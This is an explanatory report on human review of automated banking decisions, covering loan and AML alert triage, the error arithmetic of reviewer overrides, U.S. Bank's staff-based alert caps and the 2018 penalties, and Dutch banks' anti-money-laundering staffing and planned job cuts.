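# Human review of automated decisions in banks and other lenders

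## What the reviewers of automated decisions do, and when they help

Banks and other lenders use software to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments and stop doubtful trades. Each score, flag, recommendation or ruling the software produces about a customer, payment or trade is an automated decision. Banks also pay people, called reviewers, to check these decisions. A reviewer can confirm a decision or change it, and a change is called an override.

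Legislators often require human review, but it is less clear whether it improves the final decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed. Operators have caught machine errors in some settings, but critics see little evidence that a person and a system together reliably decide better than either alone.

### A loan application and a flagged payment

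*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs, largely from interviews with 19 experts, how a German bank handles an application for a consumer loan. The system combines the bank's records of the customer's account with a credit score from an outside agency, applies management's rules, and shows the result as a traffic light. The front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan on green and refuse it on red. Yellow means that the rules gave no clear answer. The adviser then passes the file to a risk analyst, who weighs further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. In US mortgage lending, the underwriter judges whether a loan is sound.

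One adviser told the researchers about a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the severance easily covered the gap, but the rating system couldn't account for this and treated him as having no income. Hard information consists of facts that a bank can easily record as data, such as income and past defaults. Soft information is difficult to record this way, such as a borrower's account of a lawsuit or a family's promise of support. The couple's plan was soft information in practice, because the form had no field for it. Human judgment can also hurt the customer. In another interview, the researchers heard about a credit department that turns down a sound business because the bank once had a default in the same industry.

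More people review a flagged payment. Suppose a customer of a US bank makes a string of cash deposits, each a little under $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash. The monitoring software raises an alert, flagging the case for a person to review. An alert analyst then closes the case as harmless, keeps the customer under watch or escalates the case, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026). If the case is escalated, an investigator goes through the account history and what the bank knows about the customer, searches outside sources and recommends what to do. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US supervisors use to examine banks under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the findings then typically go to a final decision-maker, who may be one person or a committee. This decision-maker chooses whether to file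 a suspicious activity report, which a bank must send to the Treasury when it suspects that a transaction is linked to crime.

The bank does not have to prove that a crime took place, and the decision to file is, in the manual's words, "an inherently subjective judgment". Many alerts are false positives, meaning that the activity has a harmless explanation, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. For this reason, the 30-day deadline for filing starts when a reviewer has looked at the activity and concluded that it is suspicious, not when the alert appears.

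### Four ways to arrange the checking

The German adviser sees a light on every application and decides each one. The known weakness of this case-by-case review is that the adviser may simply follow the light. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person not to act because the machine showed a low risk (omission), or to act because it showed a high one (commission). Reviewers do not always make these errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare call workers whose screening tool had displayed some miscalculated scores, and found that their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment.

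Under referral, a person sees only the cases that the software passes on. The yellow light and the alert queue work this way, and so does fraud review, where an analyst releases or refuses payments that the software has held. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, runs a program called Desktop Underwriter that returns a "Refer with Caution" result when a loan's combined risks are too high (*B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations*, 2023). If errors in the credit report caused the result, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* directs the underwriter to correct the data and resubmit the file, or in some cases allows the lender to underwrite the loan by hand. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves the term "human in the loop" for active participation in decisions. It places fraud detection under "human on the loop", where the software runs by itself and people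 step in when something looks wrong.

Some reviewers check a sample of decisions after they have been made. Fannie Mae has lenders re-check finished loans to confirm that documents support the conditions the program set and that the final terms match the data behind the decision. Bank examiners use a similar method to test money-laundering controls. Under the FFIEC procedures, they review a selection of decisions to file or not to file suspicious activity reports. They also look through customer accounts for unusual activity and check whether the monitoring system detected it. Sampling happens too late to help most of the customers concerned, but it can find errors in cases that the software never flagged.

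In the remaining arrangement, maker-checker, a second employee approves what a first one entered. Citi recommends it to business customers, reasoning that everyone makes a mistake sooner or later. But the second employee can also miss a mistake, as happened at Citi itself. In March 2024, a Citigroup filter for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros. According to the Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), the employee left the zeros in, the payments checker missed them, and the bank credited the account with $81 trillion. A third employee found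 the problem 90 minutes after the payment was posted, after noticing a discrepancy in the bank's account balances.

No money left the bank. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes the bank's statement that a payment of that size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped it. But the software's original error was apparently a false positive on $280, and correcting it manually produced a much larger error. It may also matter that the employee who noticed the larger error was looking at different information from the two who missed it.

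### How many reviewers a bank needs

Suppose a hypothetical bank's software raises 60,000 alerts a month, and each takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 20,000 hours. If a full-time employee has 120 productive hours a month, the bank needs the equivalent of about 167 full-time employees. A team of thirty would have 3,600 hours, enough to review 10,800 alerts, or 18% of the total. A bank with that team would have to hire more reviewers, spend less time on each alert, automate some of the review, or raise the alert threshold, which is the risk score at or above which the software raises an alert.

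Few public figures exist for how long a review takes. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses 20 minutes and labels the number hypothetical. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a fraud analyst takes a median of six minutes and notes that no public source exists for the figure. A real team may have far longer. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes three full-time analysts who look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass money along. The analysts received 302 alerts in the first month of a new system. If each analyst had 120 productive hours that month, they would have had a little over 70 minutes per alert. The old rules had produced 211 alerts a month, of which 61% proved useful, compared with 89% under the new system.

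Hurrying makes reviews worse, which is easy to overlook because the queue still empties. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of cases times the time each needs must not exceed the reviewer hours available. When it does, reviewers skip some cases or read all of them less carefully. The paper cites patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

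Citibank's London branch ran into the same constraint in 2022, when the invasion of Ukraine brought many new sanctions. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK Treasury's sanctions office, describes a backlog at the third level of alert review, where some alerts waited several weeks for a decision while payments went through. To manage the volume, the bank loosened its guidance so that staff had to request a block on an account under investigation only if they had evidence that a sanctioned person owned at least half of the entity. OFSI considered that this raised the risk of leaving accounts open. It imposed a £4.7 million penalty for these and other failings.

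Automating the review can also get a bank into trouble with its supervisors. The law firm Willkie (2026) reports on an order in which the US national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), faulted a bank whose triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that should have gone to a person.

Raising the threshold is the cheapest choice and the hardest for outsiders to see. The FFIEC procedures state that alert volume "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels", but U.S. Bank did roughly that when it limited alerts to the number some 30 investigators could review. In the Rwandan study, the software could cut the workload to fit a small team, but at that setting it caught only about 3.8% of the laundering and left the rest to tips, audits and other channels. In a December 2024 order against Bank of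 America, the OCC found both unsuitable thresholds for turning alerts into investigations and too few resources for the investigations themselves.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

A fully staffed team can still make decisions worse. The catch rate, c, is the share of the software's wrong decisions that reviewers put right. The wrongful reversal rate, f, is the share of its right decisions that reviewers make wrong. If the software errs at rate e, the error rate after review is

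e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

where e(1 − c) is the errors that reviewers missed and (1 − e)f the errors that they added. Review lowers the total only if the errors it removes, ec, outnumber the ones it adds, (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the break-even point: review helps only if e is above f/(c + f).

With invented but not outlandish rates of c = 60% and f = 2%, 10,000 decisions come out as follows.

| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Put right | Made wrong | Wrong after review |
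|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 (3.9%) |
| about 3.2% (break-even) | 323 | 194 | 194 | 323 (3.2%) |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 (about 2.4%) |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. They wrongly overturn only one correct decision in fifty, but once the software is accurate enough, there are so many correct decisions that the reviewers introduce more errors than they fix. A bank that improves its software without changing its review process can therefore end up with more errors than if it had dropped the review.

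*Who Should Verify?* (2026) also measures the benefit of review as the number of errors the reviewer corrects minus the number of right answers the reviewer makes wrong. If the reviewer's answer always stands, the gain in accuracy is the software's error rate minus the reviewer's error rate after reading the software's answer. Testing underwriters on files without showing them the score could give the wrong number, since the score may sway them.

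The calculation also explains much of the appeal of referral. Software that errs on 1% of all loans might err on 10% of the ones it marks yellow, and the same reviewers would cut that rate to 5.8%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which uses an environmental case, proves in general that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. It also proves that adding review capacity brings diminishing returns when the cases that gain most from review go first.

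Referral does not, however, address errors that the software cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-benefit payments. Even when the software found every error of the kinds it was assumed able to detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 27.

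### What the error sum leaves out

The sum counts all errors equally, which gives absurd results for alerts. Industry estimates, which *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats at second hand, put false positives above 95% of alerts. If the figure were exactly 95%, an analyst who closed every alert unread would let every flagged launderer through but still cut the error rate from 95% to 5%. The catch rate and the wrongful reversal rate would both be 100%.

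In the model in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review saves money when the software's chance of error exceeds the error rate after review by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The right cut-off therefore varies with the kind of decision. Suppose a review costs $10 and leaves 2% of cases wrong. The cut-off is a 3% chance of error if a mistake costs $1,000, and 12% if it costs $100.

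Both c and f change with workload, as the evidence on patent examiners suggests, and with the kind of error. *PixSim* assumes that fraud analysts refuse 85% of flagged payments made by account thieves, who leave traces in the device data, but only 55% of those where a swindler has talked the victim into paying. The simulator's makers guessed these figures. Measured evidence comes from face recognition, where *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter software settings left fewer errors, but people found the remaining ones harder to spot. Lending software may not behave the same way, but if it does, the catch rate falls as the software improves. At c = 30% and f = 2%, break-even rises from 3.2% to 6.25%.

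Few banks could fill in the formula from their own records. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, advises organisations to log every override with its reasons, test reviewers on samples, and try "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading material. It also warns that reviewers can introduce their own errors. A log shows how many overrides there were, but someone still has to establish which were right. A lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repaid, but not whether a refused one would have. A bank that closes an alert may never find out what the customer was doing.

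Some review serves purposes other than accuracy. A refused applicant may want to appeal to a person, a supervisor wants someone who can account for the decision, and the law sometimes requires a human decision, as it can in German consumer credit. A bank might reasonably accept a few more errors to offer a working appeal. Züger and colleagues draw on a list of nine roles by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and co-authors, including giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person concerned and slowing the process down. The list also covers people who are there mainly to absorb liability, a use Züger and colleagues object to unless the reviewer has the means to influence the outcome.

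## U.S. Bank: alerts limited to what some 30 investigators could review

For about ten years U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited how many alerts its anti-money-laundering software could raise, largely because it had too few people to review more. Prosecutors charged the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, in 2018, and the company agreed that their account of the facts was true. Most of what follows comes from that account, the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

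### How the software chose whom to flag

The bank began using SearchSpace, a commercial monitoring program, in April 2004. One part, Security Blanket, scored every transaction each month for how unusual it was for that customer. The software then added up the scores for each account or customer and raised alerts on those with the highest totals for investigators to review, according to the *Complaint* (2018) in a civil suit brought by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York on behalf of the Treasury.

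The bank also had to choose how far down the ranking the alerts should go. The standard method is to set an alert threshold and review every customer who reaches it, however many there are. U.S. Bank followed the vendor's recommendation and had the software produce a fixed number of alerts each month. That number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank had grown.

A quota does the most damage when there is the most suspicious activity to find. In an invented example, a total score of 80 deserves a look, and 500 customers reach it in March and 900 in April. A threshold of 80 would produce 900 alerts in April. A quota of 500 would leave out 400 customers whose scores would have got them reviewed in March, only because other customers scored higher. The effective cut-off rises whenever the bank takes on more customers or money laundering increases, without anyone deciding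 to raise it.

In 2005 the bank started adding Queries, rules that searched the transactions for particular signs of suspicious activity. It usually justified cutting the Security Blanket quota by saying that investigators should spend their time on Queries, which were more likely to find something. This argument was weak because the bank had only 22 Queries and capped the six that typically raised the most alerts.

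For several Queries on wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate through a "triage" process that the bank did not write down until its regulator, the OCC, asked about it in April 2014. The wire report for June 2013 flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly counted twice. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank also did not let Queries raise an alert on an account that had already had one in the past 90 days, however high the new score and even if the first alert had led to a report. This presumably saved investigators from looking at the same behavior twice, but it meant that a customer the bank had just reported could go three months without a new Query alert.

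The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) cites a review of three sample Queries, which found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The *Complaint* puts the figure for 2013 at "as many as 6,000", so 6,888 is best read as an estimate too. By either figure, the rule suppressed about as many productive alerts from these three Queries as Security Blanket raised in total that year.

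### Too few investigators

For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it had 32 according to the *Complaint* and 30 according to FinCEN. Apart from investigators who came with banks it bought, the number barely rose. Human resources and compliance staff complained that the bank paid investigators below the market rate and that competitors were hiring them away, but the bank did not raise the investigators' salaries. The chief compliance officer appointed in 2007 had no experience in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, and neither did the lawyer this officer chose to run the AML department.

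People in the department understood early that the staff shortage was limiting alerts. A 2005 document described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and listed this as a risk. On December 1, 2009, the AML officer sent the chief compliance officer a memo about the growing workload. Compared with 2007, the department expected to file 47% more suspicious activity reports, answer 123% more inquiries from law enforcement and make 160% more closure recommendations, with 15.6% more staff. Each employee would handle about 27% more reports than in 2007, and almost twice as many inquiries. The memo described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring.

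The request went unanswered. The AML officer sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

The shortage also limited alerts that did not come from the software. In July 2010 employees proposed a database of subpoenas and other legal demands, which they expected to produce 340 alerts a month. The AML officer replied that the new alerts were "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them". The bank did not adopt the proposal at that time, nor a narrower one that covered only grand jury subpoenas, although FFIEC's manual says that receiving such a subpoena should cause a bank to review the account.

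### Testing what lay below the cut-off

A bank can use below-threshold testing to find out whether its alert threshold is too high. It takes a sample of cases that fell just short of raising an alert, has investigators review them as if they were alerts, and counts how many lead to a report. The bank is missing little near the threshold if almost none do, but it should lower the threshold if many do.

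U.S. Bank ran such tests on several Queries from at least 2007, and the results were bad. According to the 2009 memo, 17 of 47 cases had led to a suspicious activity report, which is 36% (the memo mistakenly gives 26%). In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests told the AML officer that the share of cases leading to a report had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year for the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives an average of 50%.

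Half is a very high rate for cases that the bank was ignoring. The share of alerts just below the cut-off that would lead to a report is a better guide to what one more investigator would find than the share among alerts already being reviewed. At U.S. Bank, that investigator could have expected to file a report on half of those cases. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but could not, because nobody was free to review the extra alerts.

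In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason given in the minutes was that a "majority" of the customers the tests had identified would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this argument had acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers rose above the threshold. The primary reason, as U.S. Bancorp later agreed, was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the OCC could ask to read them.

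A new AML officer joined in July 2012 and soon ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced the quota with fixed score thresholds, which they had chosen to keep alerts at about 500 a month. The software then produced between 380 and 610 a month. Someone who inspected only the settings would have seen a bank using thresholds, as it was supposed to. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

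The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials not to fit the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010 the bank handed over documents that showed monthly alert targets and test results, but its officials did not disclose that the bank had set the caps according to its resources, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. In 2013 the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the AML program after a promotion, removed references to alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The practice came to light after February 2014, when a new OCC examiner, who had previously worked at the bank, found evidence of it and began asking questions.

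### How many reports the bank missed

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank re-examined old transactions using its corrected methods. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. These totals cover several failings, only some of which concern the alert limits. FinCEN breaks the totals down as follows.

| What the bank re-examined | Period | Late reports | Value of transactions |
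|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers | January to June 2014 | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the late reports in the first two rows to the suppression of alerts. These 1,528 reports cover $318 million and make up 72% of the late reports but only 44% of the money. The second row is harder to connect to the caps because it covers months after the bank had lifted them, so the 987 reports in the first row are a safer count of late reports linked to the caps.

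The Western Union reports had another cause. People without an account could send money at U.S. Bank's branches, and SearchSpace never received data on those transfers. Employees sometimes noticed a suspicious transfer and filled in a referral form, but the AML department did not start investigating these forms until June 2013.

The look-backs covered about six months at a time, while the caps had been in place for years, so the bank must have missed more than it later reported. The additional number is hard to estimate because lower-ranked alerts are less likely to lead to a report. A consultant whom the bank hired in 2014 sampled 68 accounts that Queries had flagged but that fell below the alert limits. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The share was about 22% among 97 accounts that fell just below the limit for Security Blanket alerts.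 Across all the look-backs, the bank filed about one report for every 11 new alerts.

The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports, or 17 a month, if it had kept its Security Blanket quota at 1,000 between April 2006 and December 2008 instead of cutting it to 500. Investigators would have had up to 500 more alerts a month to review. A manager could reasonably question whether that was a good use of scarce investigators, but that doubt would not excuse the limits on the Queries, where close to half of the tested cases led to a report.

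### How a cap makes reviewers look accurate

Reviewers' results don't reveal the harm done by a cap on alerts. In a hypothetical month, a bank should report 1,000 of its customers. Under the cap, the software raises 500 alerts, 300 of them about those customers. The investigators judge every alert correctly, filing 300 reports and closing the other 200 alerts. An auditor who re-checks their decisions will find no mistakes, even though the bank has failed to report 700 customers.

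The bank then halves the cap to 250, keeping the alerts with the highest scores, and 200 of them warrant a report. The share of alerts that lead to a report rises from 60% to 80%, false positives fall from 200 to 50, and each investigator has half as much work. Any measure that counts only alerts will show an improvement, even though the bank now misses 800 customers instead of 700.

Many of the customers missing from U.S. Bank's alerts had received high scores from its software or had already matched a rule. The bank generated no alerts for them because it capped the number of alerts, largely according to how many investigators it had. Better reviewers could not have corrected this, because reviewers can override only the decisions they see. Hiring more reviewers would have helped only if the bank had also raised the caps.

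The case documents don't measure how often the investigators were right about the alerts they reviewed. The handling of one alert suggests that a small caseload did not guarantee a careful review. In April 2011 the software flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender later convicted of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering. The analyst found 17 withdrawals ranging from about $1,000 to $250,000 and sent the branch a list of questions. A branch employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship".

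The analyst passed the questions to another division and, with a 30-day deadline approaching, closed the alert before anyone had answered them. Since no reviewer had yet found the activity suspicious, the legal deadline for filing a report may not have started to run. In November 2013, after receiving a subpoena from prosecutors, the bank filed its first report on accounts controlled by Tucker.

### The penalties and the strength of the evidence

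In February 2018 U.S. Bancorp and the bank agreed to pay $613 million. The announced penalties add up to more than this because some payments counted toward two of them, as Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) explains. The Justice Department's penalty was $528 million, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and $75 million that the bank paid to the OCC. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but treated $115 million of that as already covered, which left $70 million. The Federal Reserve added $15 million.

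Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for two years, on condition that the company kept to the agreement. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, U.S. Attorney Geoffrey Berman said the bank had run its program "on the cheap". By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improving the program and had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, over seven times as many as before.

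In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and staff memos had warned that the AML team had too few people. This was FinCEN's first penalty against a bank compliance officer for failures of this kind, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. The fine was small compared with what the bank paid, but it gave managers elsewhere a personal reason to take such memos seriously.

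The evidence about the bank's conduct is strong. U.S. Bancorp stipulated that the *Statement of Facts* was accurate, and it quotes memos and emails that employees wrote at the time. The *Complaint* carries less weight on its own because it contains the government's allegations, but the two documents agree on nearly everything relevant here. FinCEN calls the violations "willful", which in its civil cases can mean reckless disregard or willful blindness as well as intent.

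The evidence about consequences is weaker. A report records only a suspicion, so the 2,121 late reports cannot be counted as 2,121 crimes. A bank re-examining its past under a regulator's order also has good reason to file when in doubt. The record does not isolate the effect of hiring investigators, because the bank also lifted the caps, added Queries and replaced its software within the same few years.

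The case also does not show how many other banks limit alerts to what their staff can review. Authorities pursue the cases they learn about, and this one involved concealment as well as caps on alerts. A bank that openly limited its alerts, kept testing below the cut-off and found little there would be in a very different position.

### Current rules on fitting alerts to staff

FinCEN had already warned the industry, including U.S. Bank, that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless, and it had taken public action against other banks for using them. The clearest federal statement is still in FFIEC's examination procedures, which instruct examiners that alert volume should not be set "solely" to match staffing. That wording allows staffing to have some influence. The manual also expects banks to test their thresholds periodically and accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction.

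In December 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) proposed a rule that would have forbidden banks to change their monitoring because they lacked the resources to review the alerts. Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016) notes that the final version, adopted in 2016, dropped the ban. A comparison of the two texts of NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows that the ban was replaced by a requirement that a bank that has identified a need for material improvement document it and its plans to fix it. The final rule still requires adequate funding, qualified staff and thresholds designed to detect suspicious activity. A bank that capped its alerts as U.S. Bank did would probably violate some of these requirements, but a regulator would have to argue that it had.

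Federal supervisors still examine thresholds and staffing together, as the OCC did in its December 2024 order against Bank of America. In October 2025, the credit union regulator NCUA and other agencies published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports (NCUA, 2025). The answers are meant to focus banks' resources on the most useful work, but they do not change the legal requirements.

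Proposed federal rules may bring larger changes. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes the proposals, which FinCEN and most of the federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 and the Federal Reserve in July. Banks would have to concentrate resources on higher-risk customers and activities, and the Federal Reserve would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. A bank could use such rules to justify moving investigators away from alerts that rarely uncover suspicious activity. It would be much harder to justify caps like those U.S. Bank kept for years after its own tests had found suspicious activity just below them.

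## Dutch banks: 13,000 people checking for money laundering, and plans to automate part of the work

Dutch banks were also penalized, and afterwards hired far more reviewers than U.S. Bank did. By 2025, about 13,000 people, roughly a fifth of the sector's staff, worked full time in anti-money-laundering departments, according to industry figures in DutchNews' *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025). The banks now want to use AI for part of this work and cut jobs, although the government does not know how much money laundering the checks uncover.

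### Why the banks hired so many people

ING settled with Dutch prosecutors in 2018 and ABN AMRO in 2021, each for hundreds of millions of euros, over serious failures to prevent money laundering. ABN AMRO's settlement was nearly €480 million, according to Drimble's *ABN Amro toch weer berispt en beboet vanwege falend witwastoezicht* (2026). The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), supervises banks' controls against money laundering. It put banks with inadequate controls on repair programmes, which required them to fix the problems by an agreed date.

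The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined DNB's files on eight banks in *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("Large consequences, unknown returns", 2026). Six of the banks had to follow a repair programme. Most of the programmes under way in 2020 were still unfinished at the end of 2024, and most of the banks were three to four years behind schedule.

Dutch law sets out what a bank's customer checks must achieve but not how to carry them out. Banks that were unsure how much checking was enough did more than they needed to. They could mistake DNB's examples of good practice for obligations, and DNB did not always answer their questions. DNB acknowledged to the auditors that its strictness may have contributed to excessive checks. U.S. Bank had limited its alerts to the number its staff could review, but pressure from prosecutors and DNB seems to have determined how many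 people Dutch banks hired.

### What an analyst does with an alert or a customer file

Like their US counterparts, Dutch analysts judge whether the behavior behind an alert has a plausible explanation. According to the Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, the bank must report the case to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) if they cannot reasonably rule out laundering. The FIU, a government body, then decides which reports to pass to investigators.

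Dutch banks have to report "unusual" transactions, whereas banks in most EU countries have to report only "suspicious" ones. Legislators chose the lower threshold so that banks could leave more of the investigation to the FIU.

The FIU's database is a state secret, so the auditors invented reports based on real ones. In one, a man deposits €19,000 in cash in ten transactions and moves most of it to his savings account. He tells the bank that friends and relatives gave him the money at his wedding. The bank accepts that cash gifts are common in his culture, but it reports him because it cannot establish where the money came from and such deposits are unusual for the account. His explanation is soft information that an analyst can hardly verify, and an analyst who has to rule out laundering will tend to report a customer like this even if the story is probably true.

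Analysts also review customer files, either at fixed intervals or after an event such as an unexpected payment. They try to establish who the customer is, where the money comes from and what the account is for. If the customer's answers leave gaps, the bank may end the relationship. ING did this to a transport company after failing to work out what several subcontractors had done for the firm. An Amsterdam court allowed the termination and ruled that ING did not have to prove money laundering, as Transport Online's *ING mag bankrekeningen transportbedrijf beëindigen na vragen over betalingen aan onderaannemers* (2026) reports.

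### About 41 reports per employee

The eight banks in the audit used about 13,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs) to combat money laundering in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit. The banks put their costs at €1.16 billion in 2021 and about €1.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 16.7% after inflation. The Dutch Banking Association puts the figure at €1.4 billion a year. By 2024 most of the money went on regular operations, so the end of the repair programmes would not by itself bring costs back down. The finance ministry told the auditors that much of the cost came from these programmes, but this was no longer true in 2024.

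Banks' reports of unusual transactions rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. Dividing the 2024 figure by 13,000 gives about 41 reports per FTE a year, or less than one a week. At the 120 productive hours a month assumed earlier, that is about 35 hours per report.

The ratio is only a rough guide to the workload, because the same staff also review customer files and investigate many alerts that never lead to a report. One report may cover a single transaction or a long series. The 530,000 reports also come from all banks, while the 13,000 FTEs work at eight, so the ratio at those eight is probably a little below 41.

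It is also unclear how many of the reports concerned real laundering. In 2024 the FIU declared 118,408 reports suspicious, equal to 3% of the reports it received from banks and all other reporting businesses, down from 14% in 2020. The other 97% were not necessarily harmless, because the FIU has too few people to assess every report and does not record which ones it has looked at. The Court of Audit counted 64 full-time equivalent staff at the FIU, about one for every 200 at the banks. Hiring more analysts at the banks would do little to improve detection if nobody at the FIU reads the extra reports.

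Even among the reports that the FIU declares suspicious, it is hard to tell how many involve money laundering. The FIU groups reports into case files and gives each file a label, such as "money laundering", which applies to every report in it. Counted this way, the yearly share of suspicious transactions linked to laundering has varied between 33% and 67%, possibly because the FIU took on more laundering files in some years than in others.

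The auditors could at least judge how well the banks had written their reports. They scored reports from 2023 between 1 and 6, checking, for example, whether each one explained who was involved and why the bank had investigated. Three of the five larger banks averaged 4.8 or 4.9, another 3.8 and the last 2.7. At one large bank, scores were considerably lower in a week when it filed unusually many reports, mainly because staff had pasted in standard text without explaining the case. The auditors saw signs that such peaks came from deadlines in the repair programmes, such as a promise to finish a task by the end of the quarter. If so, the supervisor's deadlines led to more reports but made some less useful.

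### Foreign-sounding surnames

The auditors also looked at the names in 217 reports that banks had filed on suspicion of money laundering. In 61.8% of them, the person had a foreign-sounding surname, most often one linked to the Middle East or Eastern Europe. That percentage was out of proportion to the share of people in the Netherlands with a migration background.

The auditors treated the result as a possible sign of discrimination, not proof. Banks must apply sanctions law and consider lists of high-risk countries, so they look more closely at transactions with those countries. Migrant workers may also appear in reports more often because they are more often victims of labor exploitation. The auditors could not determine whether such reasons explained the whole difference, because they had not audited the banks and so did not know what criteria the banks used.

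The figure also doesn't show whether software or people caused the imbalance. If about 62% of all alerts concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, the imbalance would have started with the software, and the analysts would have passed it on. If the share among alerts was much lower, the analysts would have been more likely to report these customers than others. To find out, researchers would need the alerts that analysts closed, which banks do not send to the FIU.

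In interviews, mosques told the auditors that banks often questioned their transactions, including domestic transfers unrelated to cash collections. Catholic and Protestant churches said banks now questioned them mostly when their board members changed. Of the 149 hospitality businesses in the audit, 70% said their bank had not checked them at all, although the sector handles a lot of cash and has a higher risk of laundering. These are the customers' own accounts, but they also suggest that banks did not consistently check riskier customers more intensively.

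According to DNB's *Integriteitstoezicht in Beeld 2026* (2026), the banks have since improved on the narrow definitions of discrimination that most of them used and have taken steps on training and communication. The large banks have made the most progress.

### The plans to cut jobs

In October 2025, executives from ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank and ASN Bank told a conference that the hiring drive was over because they had cleared their backlogs. Together, the Dutch banks expected to lose about 2,600 anti-laundering jobs within two years, a fifth of the total. Several banks have also announced wider cuts.

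| Bank | Announced | Planned cut | Part that concerns laundering checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASN Bank | November 2025 | About 25% of its workforce | Not specified |
| ABN AMRO | November 2025 | 5,200 FTEs by 2028, compared with 2024 | Included in a cut of some 35% across three areas |
| ING | March 2026 | About 1,250 operational roles worldwide | Mainly customer checks and similar work |

DutchNews' *Unions shocked by ABN Amro's plan to slash 5,200 jobs* (2025), citing the newspaper AD, reports that ABN AMRO's 35% cut covers customer service, operations and money-laundering checks combined. The cut in money-laundering checks alone could therefore be larger or smaller. ABN AMRO expects about half of its overall reduction to come from people leaving voluntarily.

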